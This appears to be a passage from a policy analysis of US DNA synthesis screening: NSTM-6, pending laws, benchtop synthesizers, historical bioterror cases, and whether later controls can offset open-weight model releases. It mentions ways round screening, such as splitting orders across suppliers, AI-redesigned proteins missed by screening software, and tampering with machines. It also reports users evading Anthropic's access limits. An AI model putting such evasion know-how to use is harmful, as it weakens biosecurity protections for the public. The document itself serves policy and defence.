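| Revised guidance, voluntary | 2018 | October 2023 | About 5 years |
| 2024 framework: from order to text | 30 October 2023 | 29 April 2024 | 6 months |
| 2024 framework: from text to first duties | 29 April 2024 | 26 April 2025 | 12 months |
| NSTM-6: from order to text | 5 May 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 18 months |
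| NSTM-6: from text to full force | 5 November 2026 | October 2027 | 11 months |
| A law covering all suppliers | July 2023, earliest bills | Not passed by mid-November 2026 | More than 3 years |

### Eighteen months without a clear rule

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. The order, as quoted in Rutgers's advice to its scientists, required officials to "revise or replace" the framework within 90 days, which meant by early August. They published the replacement 15 months after that deadline.

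In the meantime, it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues say the order rescinded the framework, and they heard from researchers who thought the voluntary 2023 guidance had lapsed too. But on 2 October 2026, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, the lawyer Ram (2026) treated a stricter stage of the federal standard as about to begin on 13 October. He noted that officials had not delivered the guidance they had promised on it. On the government web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR still promised a replacement in September.

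The delay doesn't seem to have had a technical cause. In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies, gave the White House detailed advice in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025). It recommended that from 1 January 2026 federally funded buyers use only suppliers that had passed an independent test of basic screening. The consortium evidently expected that this could be arranged in about six months. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* attributes the delay to the administration largely losing interest in biosecurity until AI incidents in 2026 revived it.

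Screening probably weakened less in practice than in law, since many large suppliers follow the IGSC's protocol regardless of government policy. The new policy is also considerably stricter than the old one, so the episode was not a loosening overall. But it shows the weakness in relying on a rule that can change. A developer that published a model in April 2025 because the framework was about to take effect could not have withdrawn it in May. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, the month the replacement was due, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the day before NSTM-6 appeared.

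The American advocacy group ARI had already warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked Congress to put the screening requirements into law. Companies are less likely to pay for screening systems if they expect the next president to drop the requirements.

### What NSTM-6 requires

Under a new U.S. policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of genetic code) with NIST-verified software, check who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.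 The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers.

The main improvement over the 2024 framework is that someone other than the supplier checks whether screening works. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get orders past them. Companies that run screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so reporting no longer depends only on suppliers' willingness to report their own customers.

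Buyers face the policy's penalties. A researcher who uses an uncertified supplier can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories order.

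But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and most people who might build a weapon don't have a federal grant. It would affect a lone attacker only indirectly, if suppliers find it simpler to screen all their customers than to sort them by funding. NTI points out that nothing requires this, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Hopkins cites an estimate that about 75 percent of American life sciences research receives federal funding. This gives most suppliers a strong commercial reason to qualify, though it may not sway the few that don't care.

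Specialists gave the policy cautious approval. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT as saying that the policy will make DNA harder to misuse. Esvelt also thinks someone could still get around the 50-letter minimum by ordering short pieces from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that many ways to make a dangerous pathogen don't involve ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding.

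### Congress and the open letter

NSTM-6 is an executive policy, so a later president could weaken it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. A law would be harder to undo and could cover private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States to screen orders and customers. It also provides for audits and for tests that try to trick suppliers, according to Franz (2026) in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, appears to be the one from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk calls narrower than the Senate's.

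Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill still pending then. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary site, S. 3741 gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to issue regulations. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, the rules might not appear until March 2028, and suppliers would presumably need time to comply.

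Industry opposition doesn't explain the delay. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the open letter of June 2026, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA synthesis companies among the other signatories, along with Nobel laureates and national security officials from both parties. FAI, a technology policy group, organised the letter with IFP.

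The *Open Letter*, published in full by GEN (2026), called on Congress to act "this session". The signatories wanted the screening requirement to cover synthesis machines too, and wanted suppliers to record their sales so that investigators could trace an attack even if no single order had looked dangerous. They admitted that the evidence on AI's current contribution to biological risk is mixed, but said the case for screening doesn't depend on it.

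Suppliers have a commercial reason to want such a law. Gammack, who heads a company that screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, who can then buy from a competitor that doesn't check. A law would impose the same burdens on both companies. It might also favor large companies over small ones, and Hopkins warns that badly designed rules could protect established firms.

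Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But the 18 include bills, letters, strategies and reports, and only the 2024 framework imposed a duty on people who buy DNA. One of the bills, from 2023, became part of a larger Senate package on pandemic preparedness, but the package did not pass before that Congress ended.

### How fast did rules change after a shock?

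The United States has tightened its controls on the pathogens themselves more quickly, each time after an alarming event. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a non-profit supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. The supplier sent the bacteria, and its staff became suspicious when he rang to complain about the delivery time. Because it was legal to own plague bacteria, prosecutors could only charge him with fraud over how he had ordered them.

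The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which became law on 24 April 1996, required the US Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. From 15 April 1997, laboratories that sent or received listed organisms had to register and document each shipment. Laboratories that already had listed organisms and never shipped them could still keep them without reporting them.

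That gap lasted until someone mailed letters containing anthrax in September and October 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of 26 October 2001 barred certain people, including convicted felons, from possessing listed pathogens, and made it a crime to possess any biological agent without a peaceful justification. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 12 June 2002 required everyone who had listed pathogens to register and everyone who worked with them to pass a background check. Its rules began to take effect on 7 February 2003, and laboratories had until 12 November to comply fully.

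| Event | Response | Date | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague order, May 1995 | Law on transfers | 24 April 1996 | Just under 1 year |
| Plague order, May 1995 | Transfer rules take effect | 15 April 1997 | 23 months |
| First anthrax letters, 18 September 2001 | Limits on who may possess pathogens | 26 October 2001 | 5 weeks |
| First anthrax letters, 18 September 2001 | Law on registration and background checks | 12 June 2002 | 9 months |
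| First anthrax letters, 18 September 2001 | First registration rules take effect | 7 February 2003 | Almost 17 months |
| First anthrax letters, 18 September 2001 | Deadline for full compliance | 12 November 2003 | 26 months |

These cases probably overstate how quickly Congress reacts to a biological scare alone. The 1996 law was mainly a response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people a few weeks before Harris placed his order. When the first anthrax case became public, lawmakers were already working on the PATRIOT Act in response to the 11 September attacks. Both times, the rules on pathogens became part of a much larger bill that was likely to pass anyway.

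How quickly a law took effect also depended on what it required. A ban can apply on the day the president signs it, because the police and courts already exist. Registration took longer because the government needed forms, inspectors, a database and a way to check thousands of people. DNA screening is more like registration, because even if a frightened Congress could ban the sale of dangerous sequences in a week, suppliers would still need software to recognise those sequences and staff to judge whether customers are legitimate.

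Laws passed in a hurry can also contain mistakes. In December 2004, as part of a large law on intelligence and terrorism, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus as anything with at least 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Two years later, the federal advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

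### Britain and the European Union

Other governments started later and haven't obviously moved faster. The United Kingdom published guidance on 8 October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. The British guidance is voluntary, and Hopkins notes that it has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

The European Union is taking longer but has proposed broader rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, whoever its customers are. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the act in 2027. If so, the EU will have a binding rule for private buyers before the United States does, unless Congress moves unusually quickly. However, suppliers won't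 have to comply as soon as the act is adopted.

### What slows change, and what speeds it

Congress is the most obvious obstacle. Hopkins blames partisan conflict, disputes over which committee is responsible, and the small number of bills Congress now passes overall. States could act alone, but industry groups dislike following many different rules. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required suppliers to get a state certificate. A local technology association argued that the subject needed a federal law, which Congress still hasn't passed, and the sponsors withdrew the bill after eight weeks.

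Technical standards take time because screening an order requires deciding which sequences are dangerous, and scientists have never fully agreed on that. A 2010 National Academies study concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Suppliers asked the government for an official list that year and again in 2020, arguing that without one, companies would interpret the guidance differently. NSTM-6 finally gives the job to NIST. A public list could help an attacker, so NIST will have to decide how much of it to reveal.

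Cost and funding also remain problems. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but the experts who review suspicious orders have not become cheaper to employ, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs. HHS has lost staff and budget, and NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on whether funding is available.

According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, which has no national screening rule. An attacker who found American companies too careful could order from a less careful one abroad. Hopkins is more optimistic, because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies want their business. Major Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the IGSC. American demand gives the United States influence over large exporters, but none over a small company that has no American customers.

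Some parts of the system can change quickly. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. The software's developers produced a patch without waiting for a new law or federal standard, and in a second test the patched software caught all but about 3 percent of the dangerous sequences. A supplier that already screens its orders can install better software much as the developer of a closed model can install a better filter.

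Getting every supplier to start screening is the slow part. Once they do, the government can tighten the standard fairly easily if the original rule allows for it. ARI wants Congress to write an updating process into any new law so that each change doesn't need another vote. NTI wants the Commerce Department to review its rules every two years, whereas NSTM-6 requires a review only every four.

This is a good argument for building the screening system before anyone urgently needs it, and both sides of the dispute could accept it. It also weakens the materials-first proposal to publish models now and tighten the rules later, since nothing in the record suggests a government can create a complete screening system in a few months.

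The critics have a problem too, because good physical controls could take years to put in place. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the goals of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that pays for much of this work. It hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A developer that waited for those targets would have to withhold its model for about three years, and at the pace measured in 2026, another company would publish an equally capable model long before then.

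## Can later rules reach what has already spread?

Laboratories keep buying biological supplies during the years governments spend writing rules for them. A new rule usually covers future sales, while supplies bought earlier may stay in use for a long time. Any plan to publish a model now and tighten physical controls later has to account for those earlier purchases.

Economists distinguish between a flow, the amount that changes hands over a period, and a stock, the amount that exists at a given moment. The DNA that companies will ship next year is a flow, which a government can control by regulating a fairly small number of sellers. The DNA synthesizers already in laboratories are a stock, and to control them the government has to find their owners, some of whom may not want to be found.

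The 1997 American rules on pathogens covered only shipments, while the 2002 law also covered existing collections, at least where the holders were willing to register. A rule can therefore reach existing collections, but only if someone writes it to do so.

### Synthesizers already in laboratories

Benchtop synthesizers appeal to scientists who don't want to wait for a delivery. DNA Script says its machine makes short single strands of DNA within hours. Telesis Bio (2026) advertises a system for AI drug-discovery teams that takes less than a day to produce DNA ready for use in cells. Neither product makes a living virus. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that current rules don't deal adequately with these machines, but accepts that making a weapon still takes extensive expertise.

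There seems to be no public count of how many benchtop DNA synthesizers are in use. In the Federal Register (2023), American health officials described them as increasingly common, and sales have spread since. DNA Script has signed up distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan, and SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* reports another agreement for India.

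NSTM-6, the American screening policy of November 2026, is stricter about these machines than the framework it replaced. According to NTI, the 2024 framework covered their sale, and the new policy also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. In effect, each sequence is screened before it is made, much like an order to a DNA company. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

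The requirement apparently covers only new machines. 王 reports Gigi Gronvall's view that this leaves the many machines already in use open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to. Gronvall's expert reading of the policy is reported secondhand, but it fits NTI's description, in which federally funded scientists take on the duty when they buy a machine.

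How much this matters depends on how long the old machines last and how many more unscreened ones are added. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 machines without screening are in use, their ages are evenly spread, and each lasts ten years. If every new machine has screening from today, 500 of the old ones will still work in five years. If manufacturers sell 300 new machines a year, the old ones will by then be only a quarter of the total, but someone who wants a machine without screening will still have 500 to look for. Delaying the rule by a year would add another 300 unscreened machines.

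The United States has probably lost about a year in this way. Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers were to build screening into their machines from 13 October 2026, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). NSTM-6 won't take full effect until October 2027. Even the 2026 date was later than some groups wanted. The World Economic Forum and NTI published recommendations on benchtop machines in January 2020, and FAS, an American science policy group, urged policymakers to act before the machines became more widespread.

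On the other hand, the machines that would worry specialists most may not be on sale yet. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* suggests that new chemistry and better automation could make future models far more capable and easier to use than today's. If so, a rule that covers the next generation from its first sale would prevent most of the problem, and the machines it missed would be the least useful to an attacker.

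### How could a rule reach the old machines?

A manufacturer might be able to add screening to some internet-connected machines with a software update. That would be cheap, but it would miss machines that have never been online, and an owner might decline the update.

Controlling supplies is a better way to reach machines that have already been sold. A synthesizer uses up chemicals every time it runs, and some machines accept only the manufacturer's own cartridges. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework asked manufacturers to sell these supplies only to legitimate users, including users who had bought their machines earlier, and to track machines that passed to new owners. A stricter version could make manufacturers refuse supplies for any machine that hadn't received the update, so its owner would soon be unable to use it. This works less well for older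 designs that run on chemicals from several suppliers, and IFP wants a standard process for screening buyers of the chemicals as well.

Congress would probably have to provide the authority. In 2025, ARI asked it for clearer powers to regulate synthesis, specifically including benchtop machines. The Senate bill on screening covers companies that sell the machines, but *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this provision applies only at the point of sale. NTI wants the final law to cover resellers too. Some targets also overlook machines already sold. Suppliers could meet the 80 percent screening target that Monrad and colleagues set for 2030 even if every machine they had sold before 2027 kept working without any checks.

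Screening built into a machine also has to withstand tampering by its owner. Transformer expects this protection to be difficult to maintain, for much the same reason that safeguards in open-weight models are: the person being restrained has the whole system at home and plenty of time to work on it. HHS accordingly advises manufacturers, in its *SynNA Companion Guide*, to secure the devices as well as verify who buys them.

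Offline machines are a harder case, but IFP argues that modern cryptography allows central screening even without a network connection. The screener could, for example, attach a digital signature to each approved sequence. The user would carry the signed sequence to the machine, which would run nothing without a valid signature. The list of dangerous sequences would stay with the screener. The alternative is to put the screening software in the machine. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* mentions a company, Radical Numerics, that says its model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. However, the machine's owner would then have a copy of the screening model to study, and the manufacturer would need a way to update it.

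### Equipment that nobody is watching

Laboratories sell equipment when they close or upgrade, and it may pass through dealers and auctions to buyers the manufacturer doesn't know about. A rule could require sellers to check the buyer and report the sale. This would create records of sales by honest dealers, but not of private sales between people who ignore the rule.

A case in Las Vegas shows how long a whole laboratory can escape attention. At the end of January 2026, local police and the FBI searched a house there and, according to news reports at the time, found laboratory equipment and refrigerators holding vials of unidentified liquid. Officials linked the house to the owner of an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California. A city inspector had discovered the Reedley site in December 2022 after noticing a garden hose attached to a supposedly empty warehouse, and federal agents arrested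 the owner in October 2023. If the link is right, the Las Vegas search came more than two years after the arrest, although investigators already knew whose property to look for.

The early reports did not establish what was in the Las Vegas vials or give good reason to think that anyone there was building a weapon. The case is discouraging evidence about detection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* likewise says that unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. It adds that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

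A law could require private laboratories to register even if they receive no federal money and hold no listed pathogens. Most companies would comply. Investigators would still have to find any laboratory that didn't, but they would then have grounds to act against it without first proving what it was for.

### Samples and DNA in storage

Biological material decays, though sometimes too slowly to help. In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories, both elsewhere, to keep the virus. Tests showed that the virus in two of the vials could still grow after about sixty years.

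Registration had been compulsory for more than a decade by then, but laboratories can't register samples they don't know they have. Possession laws therefore work best on collections that somebody looks after. Inventories help with neglected collections, as do campaigns that let people hand over old samples without punishment.

DNA is easier to store than a live virus and easier to overlook, since a tube of it looks like any other tube. A company that starts screening tomorrow can't control the fragments it mailed last year, but it may still know where they went. With the records that NSTM-6 requires, a supplier that gets better screening software could recheck its old orders and tell the authorities about anything the earlier version missed. Investigators would then have a name and an address to start from. Suppliers can't recheck orders that left no record, which is a reason to require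 records even before governments agree on how to screen.

### A repair that took about ten months

The patch that followed the Microsoft-led study of redesigned proteins is the best-measured case of people adjusting a physical control after finding a weakness. Most screening programs compare an ordered sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack explains that this works less well when the sequence doesn't resemble anything known.

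In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. They privately warned the software's developers, worked with them on the repair, and helped distribute it before announcing the problem. Microsoft says this took about ten months. The repaired programs still missed roughly 3 percent on average, counting only the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

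The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so they had to estimate which ones would be harmful. The 3 percent is a share of the sequences tested, so it doesn't measure how many attackers would succeed. One flagged order may also lead a supplier to question all of that customer's other orders. The figure also assumes that the supplier screens orders and has installed the repair.

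Ten months is much faster than any American screening policy has moved from first draft to full force. But it is longer than the two to seven months that withholding a model's weights gained in most cases in 2026. If the weakness had come from a newly published design tool, people could have used the tool for most of a year before suppliers were ready. The Microsoft-led team avoided some of that exposure by keeping quiet, which it could do because it found the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it.

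### Published genomes and trained people

Some of biology's most sensitive information, like a released open-weight model, can no longer be recalled. DiEuliis (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, pointed out that the genetic sequences of pathogens are freely available online, so a person with access to DNA synthesis might not need a sample of the pathogen. ChinaTalk cites smallpox as a virus whose sequence has already been published.

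A materials-first advocate can find some support in this. Scientists made these irreversible releases decades ago, and physical obstacles have had to provide much of the protection since. A critic would reply that this is a poor reason to rely on those obstacles even more, particularly by releasing a model that can explain the published material to people who couldn't otherwise use it.

Later rules can only affect information that hasn't come out yet. Wittmann and colleagues, for example, kept their most sensitive data and code out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that decides which researchers may have them. If that arrangement proves too strict, IBBIS can relax it. Journals and funders could ask scientists to handle new protocols the same way, though this would make it somewhat harder for others to check or build on the work.

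Trained people can't be recalled either, and nearly all of them do useful work that a sensible government wouldn't want to stop. Rules can control which laboratories they enter, as American background checks for access to listed pathogens do. Governments can also give people a reason to stay in legitimate jobs. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Skills fade without practice and people eventually retire, but a model can now answer some of the questions that once required finding a trained person.

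### Suppliers in other countries

Foreign DNA companies pose a different problem because their sales are ongoing but outside the regulator's power. ChinaTalk warns that a single underregulated supplier can become a loophole for everyone. Gammack similarly objects that buyers could easily get around a California screening bill by ordering from another state.

Part of the answer is to attach conditions to trade. NTI wants the American law to cover sales to foreign as well as domestic customers, so that companies couldn't apply weaker safeguards to orders from abroad. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards so that a foreign supplier could follow one set of procedures in several markets. It also notes that New Zealand is working on screening alongside Britain and the European Union. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda for talks on AI between the American and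 Chinese governments. It argues that neither government has a strong reason to refuse, because screening is relatively easy to verify and the cost falls mostly on DNA suppliers.

None of these measures requires finding old equipment, and a foreign government could in principle adopt screening as quickly as the US government. But each new country that makes or imports synthesizers before it has rules builds up its own stock of them, which an agreement between Washington and Beijing in 2028 would not remove.

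### How do machines compare with files?

| What has already spread | Can the holder copy it? | Does it wear out? | What does the holder need in order to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchtop synthesizers | No | Yes, over years | Chemicals, parts and repairs |
| Live samples | Yes, with skill and equipment | Often, but some last for decades | A laboratory |
| Stored DNA | Yes, with ordinary laboratory methods | Slowly | A laboratory and further materials |
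| Published genomes and protocols | Yes, perfectly | No | Skill, a laboratory and materials |
| Trained people | Slowly, by teaching others | Skills fade and people retire | A laboratory and materials |
| Model weights | Yes, perfectly | No | Computing hardware and electricity |

The critics are right that a machine is easier to bring back under control than a file. A government can cut off the machine's supply of chemicals, buy it, or wait for it to break. If it finds 950 of 1,000 machines, it has removed most of the opportunity for misuse because the missing 50 don't multiply, whereas someone with one surviving copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more in an afternoon.

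But physical controls can't always be tightened later. New rules can cover the next order of DNA and can mostly reach machines that depend on their manufacturer, but they can hardly reach an unregistered freezer. Live samples also fit poorly into the critics' contrast between physical materials and released models, because organisms can reproduce. For some physical stocks, failing to control the first sale is nearly as permanent as publishing a file.

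The best argument for controlling materials first is that a new rule on supplies can restrain even people using weights published years earlier. But such a rule does much less to restrain someone who already has an unscreened synthesizer, enough chemicals and a place to work. How well later rules protect against a published model therefore depends partly on how much uncontrolled equipment is in circulation when they take effect, and that amount grows as long as manufacturers sell machines without screening. A developer who publishes weights in 2026 because controls on benchtop synthesizers are due in 2027 should account for all the unscreened machines sold before those controls take effect.

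## Would a first AI-assisted attack leave time to tighten controls?

Anyone who wants to publish models now and tighten physical controls later has to explain what would prompt a government to act in time. The usual answer is that somebody will try to use a model in an attack, the harm will be limited, and frightened officials will close the gaps before a worse attack. People who work on AI risk call this a "warning shot". It would help only if society came through it in reasonable shape, somebody recognized it as an attack, and investigators worked out what had made it possible.

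### How bad would the first attack be?

A failed attempt would be the best warning, since nobody would be hurt and the attackers may leave equipment and records behind. A local attack with an agent that doesn't spread from person to person would be terrible for its victims, but the amount of agent the attacker had would limit the harm. After either event, the government could tighten supply rules and expect this to make a second attack harder.

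Once an attacker releases a contagious agent, it keeps spreading from person to person without anyone ordering more DNA. Stricter screening of DNA orders might prevent the next attack, but it would not slow the current outbreak.

Suppose an attack infects 100 people and the total then doubles every five days. After sixty days, the total will have doubled twelve times, to 409,600.

| Day | Total infections if they double every 5 days | Total infections if they double every 10 days |
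|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 40 | 25,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 409,600 | 6,400 |

Even the fastest American policy on DNA screening took 18 months to impose its first requirements. Congress restricted who could possess pathogens within five weeks of the first anthrax letters of 2001, but the faster outbreak in this example would have reached 12,800 people in that time.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and governments impose restrictions. But those are public health measures, which can start much sooner than a new supply rule. The widely used 7-1-7 target gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to put an initial response in place. Officials who met that target here would be acting by day 15, when the total was 800.

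Vaccines take longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, aims to have vaccines ready for emergency use within 100 days of scientists recognising a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Even 100 days would allow twenty doublings in this example, so testing and isolation would have to slow the outbreak long before a vaccine was available.

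A plan to tighten controls after the first attack relies on the attack failing, staying local, or meeting a very good public health response, none of which the people who decide to publish a model can control.

### Did people notice past attacks?

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, caught salmonella after eating or working at local restaurants. Nobody died. Members of a nearby religious commune had contaminated the food to test a plan for keeping residents away from a county election. Health officials considered sabotage but at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack was discovered about a year later, after the commune's leaders fell out and its guru publicly accused his former deputies.

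*A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) uses the case to show how hard such outbreaks are to investigate. It was published thirteen years after the poisonings, reportedly because officials had feared it would inspire imitators.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo came even closer to providing an ideal warning. In the summer of 1993, people in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained about a foul smell and a mist coming from the group's headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that residents made 118 complaints on 1 July alone. Officials photographed the mist, and collected and refrigerated some fluid from the outside of the building. They asked to inspect the building but accepted the group's refusal.

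The group had been trying to start an anthrax epidemic. The attempt failed, and researchers who surveyed local doctors in 1999 found no sign that anyone had caught the disease. The public learned what the mist was in May 1996, nearly three years after the complaints. By then, police were investigating Aum Shinrikyo because it had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The fluid didn't reach a laboratory until late 1999.

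The authorities had witnesses, photographs and a physical sample, but still got no warning because nobody suspected a biological attack. The group also had time to try other weapons. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, dates the start of the group's public campaign of terror to June 1994, when members released nerve gas in Matsumoto, nine months before the subway attack. Police spent much of that time suspecting a local man whose wife was among the victims. According to *Anthrax revisited*, several more of the group's anthrax attempts failed, and investigators have uncovered only a small part of its programme. If a group this large could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, other failures may well have gone unnoticed too.

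The authorities noticed the American anthrax letters much sooner. The first recovered letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, and doctors in Florida confirmed the first case on 4 October (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002, *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States*). In all, 22 people fell ill and five died.

Even this was too slow to stop the attacker from mailing more letters, postmarked 9 October. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) lists when each patient's symptoms began and when a laboratory identified anthrax. Nine people were ill by 1 October, but only one of them had been diagnosed before the second mailing. Four of the five people who died became ill after that mailing.

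Once officials recognised the attack, they still didn't know who was in danger. When staff in a Senate office opened one of the letters on 15 October, doctors quickly gave them preventive antibiotics. The letter had passed through a Washington mail centre three days earlier. Four postal workers in the area developed symptoms on 16 October, and two of them died. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* records that a federal team visited the centre on 20 October, the day after a hospital admitted one of the centre's employees.

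| Attack | Known harm | Time until people knew it was deliberate | Time until the authorities named a culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | 751 ill, no deaths | About a year | About a year |
| Kameido, 1993 | No known cases | Almost three years | Almost three years |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22 ill, five deaths | A few weeks | Almost seven years |

Laboratories can now sequence a pathogen's genes in hours, and some cities test their sewage for viruses, so doctors would probably recognise an unusual disease sooner than in the past. These tools would help less with a common infection like salmonella, or with an attempt that made nobody ill. More harmful attacks also seem easier to notice, so a mild one may be less likely to serve as a warning.

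### How would anyone know that AI had helped?

Investigators can take years to explain an attack, even one they noticed quickly. *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001* (Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues, 2003) describes how investigators interviewed the contacts of a hospital worker who had died of anthrax, tested her belongings and traced her journeys on public transport. They never found out how she had been exposed. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had been authorised to work with anthrax all along. It named him in August 2008, a week after he had killed himself, so he never stood trial. An expert panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone didn't prove where the anthrax came from. Congress had passed its new laws on pathogens six years before the FBI named him.

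An outbreak of a contagious disease can be even harder to explain. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory.

Investigators probably couldn't tell from the pathogen that AI had helped, because a virus grown with a chatbot's advice looks the same as one grown with a textbook's. They would need the attacker's computer or the records of the company that ran the model. In January 2025, Las Vegas police took less than a week to announce that a man who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning, but they already knew who he was and had his devices. After an epidemic, investigators might not know who the attacker was or have any of the attacker's devices.

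The best public example of a company finding worrying use before any attack is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out on 10 September. Its five biological cases all involved working scientists, most of them clearly trying to get around Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries:

| Research | What Anthropic's biology filter did | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|
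| Grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily | Blocked it | The request belonged to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the user on Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and got limited help |
| Grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus | An account reseller's customer drafted the application in about an hour |
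| Collection of animal venoms, for new medicines | Mostly allowed it | Some of the same compounds could incapacitate people, and the work had state support |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Mostly allowed it | The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from these cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. All of the pathogens already cause disease, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. Users who hide their location may be keeping a programme secret or just want the best available tool. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon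 research* that people don't announce that they want to build a weapon.

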